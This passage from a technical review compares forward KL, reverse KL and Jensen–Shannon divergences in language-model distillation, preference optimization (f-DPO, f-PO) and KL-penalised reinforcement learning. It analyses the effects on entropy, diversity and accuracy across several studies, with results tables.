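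### Divergence or data source

*CRISP* used student-written texts and Zhu and colleagues used reference answers, which could explain why a different divergence performed best in each. Separating the effect of the text source from that of the divergence requires testing both divergences on both kinds of text.

Zucchet and Linderman trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on mathematics problems in twelve runs, combining three teachers (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters), two divergences (forward and reverse KL) and two kinds of text (student-written and teacher-written). Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and both kinds of text. Student-written texts gave higher entropy than teacher-written ones, but the choice of divergence had two to three times as large an effect. The researchers conclude that the loss of variety often associated with distillation on student-written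 texts comes from the reverse KL usually used with it.

Each of the twelve combinations was run only once, but the direction of the divergence effect was the same throughout. Forward KL's effect on entropy also fits the paper's rule for its minimum, which implies that in ordinary language-model training, a converged model's average entropy equals its training loss. This equality held closely in OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, measured on the data each model had last trained on.

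When Zucchet and Linderman sampled answers at a temperature of 1, training with reverse KL made the student slightly more accurate than the untrained one, while training with forward KL made it less accurate, especially on student-written texts. At a temperature of 0.6, all twelve trained students beat the untrained one, scoring between 43.0% and 46.3% against 42.9%. Forward KL's lower accuracy at the higher temperature may therefore come mostly from extra randomness, which a user can reduce when sampling. This agrees with Agarwal and colleagues' results in summarisation. The higher temperature can't explain forward KL's poor results in *CRISP*, which already used a temperature of 0.6 for evaluation.

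The entity results show that the choice of divergence and the source of the texts can interact. With forward KL, the student scored practically the same whether it trained on its own texts or the teacher's. With reverse KL, it scored almost five points lower on its own texts. That drop is large compared with the reported margins of about one point, although each score comes from a single training run. Haffoudhi and colleagues conclude that teacher-written texts alone cannot explain the advantage of their standard recipe, which combines those texts with forward KL.

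The scoring method may contribute to the six-point gap between forward and reverse KL on student-written texts. Each model answered ten times, and the most common answer counted. Voting helps most when a model's errors differ from one attempt to the next, so a student that has lost variety would gain less from it. Scores for single answers would show how much of the gap remains without voting.

Zhu and colleagues also ran another baseline, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), with forward KL, which gives a rough third comparison. In SDFT, an earlier method by Shenfeld and colleagues, the teacher also sees the answer, but the student writes the texts.

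| Method | New facts | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, reference answers | 38.0% | 66.3% |
| Reverse KL, reference answers | 11.0% | 55.7% |
| Forward KL, student-written texts (SDFT) | 10.3% | 55.7% |

Switching to student-generated texts did about as much damage as switching to reverse KL, though the two methods use separate implementations, so this is not a controlled test. A plausible explanation is that a student that hasn't learned a fact rarely generates the beginning of the right answer, so the teacher's corrections come in the middle of a wrong one. Forward KL therefore seems to need texts that contain the new facts it is used to teach.

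Readers should also check that a distillation paper used the divergence it reports. According to Zucchet and Linderman, the SDFT paper reports reverse KL, but its code computes forward KL.

### Jensen–Shannon with a moving teacher

In self-distillation the teacher usually changes along with the student, so there is no fixed target to match. *CRISP*'s first teacher, the untrained model with the concise prompt, scored 94.2% on MATH-500 and averaged 3,833 tokens per answer. After training, the reverse-KL and JS students both gave shorter answers than this first teacher. Neither length nor accuracy shows which student matched its teacher better.

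A teacher that changes during training can also amplify a divergence's effect on entropy. Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct on chemistry questions with a teacher that received feedback on how to solve them. The feedback made the teacher's outputs less varied, reverse KL reduced the student's variety further, and the reduction carried over to the next teacher. Entropy collapsed with reverse KL but not with equally weighted JS, the method's default.

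JS stayed stable in both studies, while forward KL failed in *CRISP* and reverse KL failed in the chemistry test. These results are probably the best evidence from distillation for using JS as a default, though they concern stability more than closeness to a target. They also depend on the settings, since the chemistry runs used a learning rate ten times that of *CRISP*.

JS behaved more like reverse KL than like an even compromise between the two KLs. In a longer GSM8K test by Zucchet and Linderman, only pure forward KL left the student with more entropy than it had at the start. Every mixture they tried, starting from one quarter of the way towards reverse KL, left it with less. JS also behaved much like reverse KL in *CRISP*. Both multiply the push on a missing token by the student's own small probability, which would suggest this similarity.

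Xiang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching the Way, Not the Answer*, chose JS for a related reason. They train vision-language models with GRPO and add a distillation loss on wrong answers. The teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model that receives a hint about where to look and how to reason. They argue that, because the hint changes the teacher's context, a one-directional KL could bias the match, especially when the teacher is very confident.

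There is a good case for a bounded loss here. If the student assigns a probability of 1 to a token and the teacher assigns it one in a million, reverse KL at that position is 13.8, while JS is at most 0.69. One bad token in a long wrong answer therefore can't dominate the JS loss. JS also corrects that token more weakly, but this may matter less because GRPO already penalises wrong answers.

Averaged over nine benchmarks, the method improved on plain GRPO at all three model sizes:

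| Model size | GRPO | GRPO with hints and JS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 50.6% | 61.2% |
| 4 billion | 68.1% | 71.2% |
| 8 billion | 68.8% | 71.9% |

These gains can't be credited to JS, because the hints and the distillation loss were introduced at the same time. In their main ablations, Xiang and colleagues vary the hints and the choice of answers to correct, but not the divergence.

Papers that name the same divergence may also compute different losses. To save memory, many implementations compare only the k most probable tokens. Some rescale these tokens' probabilities to add up to one, while others, including that of Xiang and colleagues, group all remaining tokens into one extra category. Zucchet and Linderman found that this choice can substantially change the student's entropy. When they used the student's own top tokens, the extra category raised entropy early in training, more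 so for smaller k, while rescaling left it almost unchanged.

### Task features behind each winner

Forward KL seems to do best when the student has to learn something to which it gives little probability, and when the texts contain the right answer. Reverse KL seems to do best when the student can already do the task and only has to drop unnecessary steps. This pattern is an inference from a handful of studies, most with one run per setting, but it agrees with how each divergence pushes on a single token.

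The 2023 experiments partly fit this pattern. Reverse KL did best on the biography task, which mostly required removing texts that did not mention science. Using a rare word means adding something new, which should have favoured forward KL, but in the word tasks the policy had to find its own examples. Forward KL's success on new facts supports the view that too few examples limited it in those tasks.

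*CRISP* is the main reason for caution, because forward KL failed there even though the researchers could compute its per-token gradient exactly. *CRISP* differed from the study by Zhu and colleagues in its goal, its use of student-written texts, its much longer answers and its schedule for updating the teacher. Any of these differences could explain why the results differed. One test would be to train the *CRISP* student with forward KL on concise solutions written in advance by a frozen teacher. If the student then shortened its answers without losing accuracy, the source of the texts or the changing teacher would have caused the original failure, rather than the goal of removing unnecessary steps.

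## Preference optimization results and what they test

Many developers align models with preference pairs, in which a person has marked one of two responses to the same prompt as better. Several papers on this kind of training, and one on reasoning, also report a good trade-off for JS. Most of them change the divergence in a penalty for moving away from the reference model, whereas Go and colleagues changed the divergence that measures distance to a fixed target, so the two kinds of experiment test different things.

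### Penalty and distance to a target

With a penalty, the policy maximises

E_π[ r(x) ] − β · D_f(π‖a)

For reverse KL this is the RLHF objective, and its optimum is the reward-tilted target. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, show that for forward KL, JS and some other divergences, every text at the optimum satisfies

r(x) = β · f′( π(x)/a(x) ) + constant

Solving this for π gives different optima for reverse KL and JS:

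Reverse KL: π(x) = a(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

JS: π(x) = a(x) / ( C · exp(−r(x)/β) − 1 )

where C is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are three texts with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reference model produces them equally often. The table shows how often the best possible policy produces each.

| Penalty | β | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
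| Reverse KL | 0.5 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| Forward KL | 0.5 | 7.5% | 13.8% | 78.7% |
| JS | 0.5 | 0.5% | 3.7% | 95.8% |
| JS | 1 | 3.6% | 11.9% | 84.5% |

Even a perfectly flexible policy with unlimited training would converge to a different distribution for each row. If the distribution in the first row were instead a fixed target, such a policy would reach it by minimising any of the divergences. So when a forward-KL penalty produces more varied text, it does so by changing the optimum, rather than by bringing the policy closer to a shared one.

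The two JS rows show a second difficulty, because a comparison at equal β mixes the shape of the penalty with its strength. Wang and colleagues use the same doubled JS as Go and colleagues. Even doubled, this JS has only half the curvature of the KLs near the reference model, so at the same β its penalty on small changes is about half as strong. In this comparison, equal β gives JS the least varied policy, and doubling β puts JS between the two KLs.

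### f-DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps the usual assumption that people's choices depend only on the difference between two texts' rewards, and replaces each reward with the formula for the optimum, so the constant cancels. DPO uses the formula for reverse KL. Wang and colleagues' f-DPO extends the method to other divergences, but not to TV, because its f′ takes only two values and the reward can't be recovered from it. Unlike Go and colleagues' method, f-DPO doesn't require users to specify a target distribution, which Wang and colleagues consider an advantage.

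The model was Pythia 2.8B, trained on Anthropic's dialogue preferences, with 25 responses sampled per prompt. The α-divergence in the table is the midpoint between forward and reverse KL.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| JS | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α-divergence | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
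| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Accuracy is presumably the share of test pairs that the model ranks as people did, so guessing would score 50%. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests 256 test pairs. In that case, the JS model ranked one fewer pair correctly than the reverse KL model, and the forward KL model did little better than chance. Some of the forward KL model's diversity may reflect how little it learned from the preferences.

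JS was nearly as accurate as reverse KL, but its entropy was only about 8% of the way from reverse KL's to forward KL's. At sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 1.4, its Self-BLEU was slightly worse than reverse KL's. But GPT-4 preferred the JS model's responses to the reverse-KL model's on the MT-Bench questions.

The two KLs are in the same order as on the 2023 alignment–diversity plot. But each penalty has its own optimum, so this order would be unsurprising even if every policy had trained perfectly. The study therefore isn't evidence that JS brings a policy closer to an explicit target.

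### A penalty in text-to-image training

Sun, Xia and colleagues (*Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, 2024) applied the same formula to images, citing the 2023 finding that JS gives a good balance. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each penalty and generated images for 400 prompts. JS had the best average on all four automatic scores of human preference, and they recommended it as the first choice in practice.

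| Score | Reverse KL | Forward KL | JS | Standard deviation (JS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | 5.812 | 5.844 | 5.884 | 0.514 |
| ImageReward | 0.619 | 0.551 | 0.631 | 0.939 |
| PickScore | 21.621 | 21.552 | 21.635 | 1.149 |
| HPS-V2 | 27.801 | 27.822 | 27.850 | 1.388 |

The standard deviations describe the spread between prompts. If one treats the two sets of images as independent samples, JS leads reverse KL by about two standard errors on aesthetics and by half a standard error or less on the other three scores. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would be more precise. Reverse KL leads by similarly small margins on both measures of how well the image fits the prompt.

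The evidence on diversity is no stronger. Average similarity between images rose from 0.805 before training to 0.845 with both JS and reverse KL. JS did slightly better on two entropy measures, but these describe the detail within one image, not the variety between images.

Sun and colleagues also work out how strongly each penalty raises the preferred item in a pair and lowers the rejected one. Suppose the preferred item is already twice as likely as under the reference model and the rejected one half as likely. Converted to log probabilities, their formula implies that reverse KL raises the preferred item as strongly as it lowers the rejected one, JS half as strongly, and forward KL a quarter as strongly. This is useful for understanding preference training, but a method that matches an explicit target has no such pairs, so the study provides very little evidence for the claim about explicit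 targets.

### f-PO and distance to the optimal policy

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *f-PO*, measure distance to a target, the optimal policy of RLHF. They prove that a perfectly flexible, perfectly trained policy would reach this target with any of their divergences. Because they can't evaluate the target over all texts, they take a few responses to each prompt and compare the policy with the target only on the relative probabilities of those responses. For an ordinary preference pair, the target gives the preferred response a probability of 99.9% and the rejected one 0.1%.

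Han and colleagues use "reverse KL" for KL(p‖π), which most other papers call forward KL. By the usual names, DPO minimises forward KL to this target, and EXO, another preference method, minimises reverse KL. The same DPO loss therefore corresponds to reverse KL in f-DPO, where the divergence is a penalty, and to forward KL in f-PO, where it measures distance to the target.

The experiments compared six divergences, including Jensen–Shannon, on Pythia 2.8B and the Anthropic dialogues. An α-divergence close to reverse KL generally had the highest win rate. The table gives win rates, judged by GPT-4, against the model before preference training and against the responses people had preferred.

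| Method | Distance to the target | Against the earlier model | Against preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Forward KL | 58.0% | 37.0% |
| EXO | Reverse KL | 73.0% | 51.0% |
| f-PO | α-divergence near reverse KL | 80.5% | 56.0% |

GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts per policy. The lead over DPO in the first column is still clear, but the lead over EXO is only about 1.3 standard errors. The scores for DPO and EXO come from an earlier paper. Han and colleagues also chose the best of several α values, whereas JS has no such setting to tune.

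On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the best results came from the other end of the range. Han and colleagues used α values very close to forward KL, with a modified loss that leaves out the reference model. This version had the top score on 16 of 20 benchmark metrics, but they did not run JS in that comparison.

The pairwise loss also treats every human choice as nearly certain. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) points out that this simplified loss doesn't preserve the original optimum in general. If people prefer one response to another 70% of the time, a policy that matched the target would imply a preference of 70%. Minimising the f-PO loss averaged over their choices gives 70% with forward KL, 81% with JS and 94% with reverse KL. So with noisy labels the divergences have different optima, much as they do when used as penalties.

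Of the preference studies, f-PO comes closest to testing Go and colleagues' 2023 claim about JS, and its results are mild evidence against JS as the best choice. The results also support the other half of Go and colleagues' conclusion, that no objective is best everywhere.

### Penalties in reinforcement learning for reasoning

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) address the loss of coverage that often follows training on verified answers. They first find the problems that the starting model already solves reliably, which for Llama-3.1-8B means in at least six of eight attempts. They penalise divergence from the starting model on these problems, using correct answers it wrote before training. On the remaining problems, they maximise the reward without a penalty.

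Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the Bird dataset to write database queries, then tested on Bird, on a second query dataset called Spider, and on mathematics. In the table, "single answer" is the answer produced by always taking the most probable token, and the last column is the average pass@k over six mathematics tests.

| Penalty | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
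|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| None (GRPO) | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Forward KL and JS preserved far more of the model's mathematical ability than reverse KL did. However, the reverse-KL run used the standard GRPO penalty with a weight of 0.01, applied to problems the model was still learning. The JS run used a weight of 0.2 and applied the penalty to problems the model had already mastered. The gap may therefore come from rehearsing old answers rather than from the choice of divergence.

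Forward KL and JS are easier to compare with each other, and their results were close. When Li and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, average pass@k with Llama was 54.4% for forward KL and 54.2% for JS. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was 70.4% for forward KL and 70.7% for JS. Other settings had larger effects. Raising the JS weight from 0.01 to 0.2 increased pass@16 on Bird from 68.1% to 72.4%. Applying the penalty to all problems increased pass@16 to 76.6%, although single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4%.

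The forward-KL version trains on the starting model's own correct answers, so on the mastered problems it comes close to minimising forward KL to an explicit target, the filter target. Its good coverage agrees with α-DPG's results at low α. The JS results show that a JS penalty can also protect coverage, but they don't test JS as a way to learn a new target.

Li and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL's mode-seeking nature. In one test, a model that initially wrote queries in five styles wrote most of them in a single style after GRPO with a reverse-KL penalty, while forward KL preserved several. But the optimum of the penalised objective doesn't explain this collapse. At that optimum, the ratio π(x)/a(x) of the trained model's probability to the reference model's depends only on the reward, so two correct answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whichever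 of these divergences is the penalty. If two styles were equally common at the start and succeeded 80% and 60% of the time, a weak reverse-KL penalty would leave them at about 57% and 43%. The collapse must have come from the path of training or from the limits of the model.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the strength of the KL penalty and the scale of the rewards matter more than whether the KL is forward or reverse. The example with three texts illustrates this, and the table shows how often the optimal policy produces the highest-reward text.

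| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.7% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 95.1% |

Switching the direction changes the share by at most 8 points, while lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises it by at least 30. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related argument that maximising average reward pushes the policy towards collapse, and that a KL penalty counteracts this pressure without removing its source, and contains it only if developers tune the penalty carefully. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome.

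These arguments are about where the optimum of a penalised objective lies, so they are not evidence for or against JS as a distance to a fixed target. They do apply to choosing β in a reward-tilted target.
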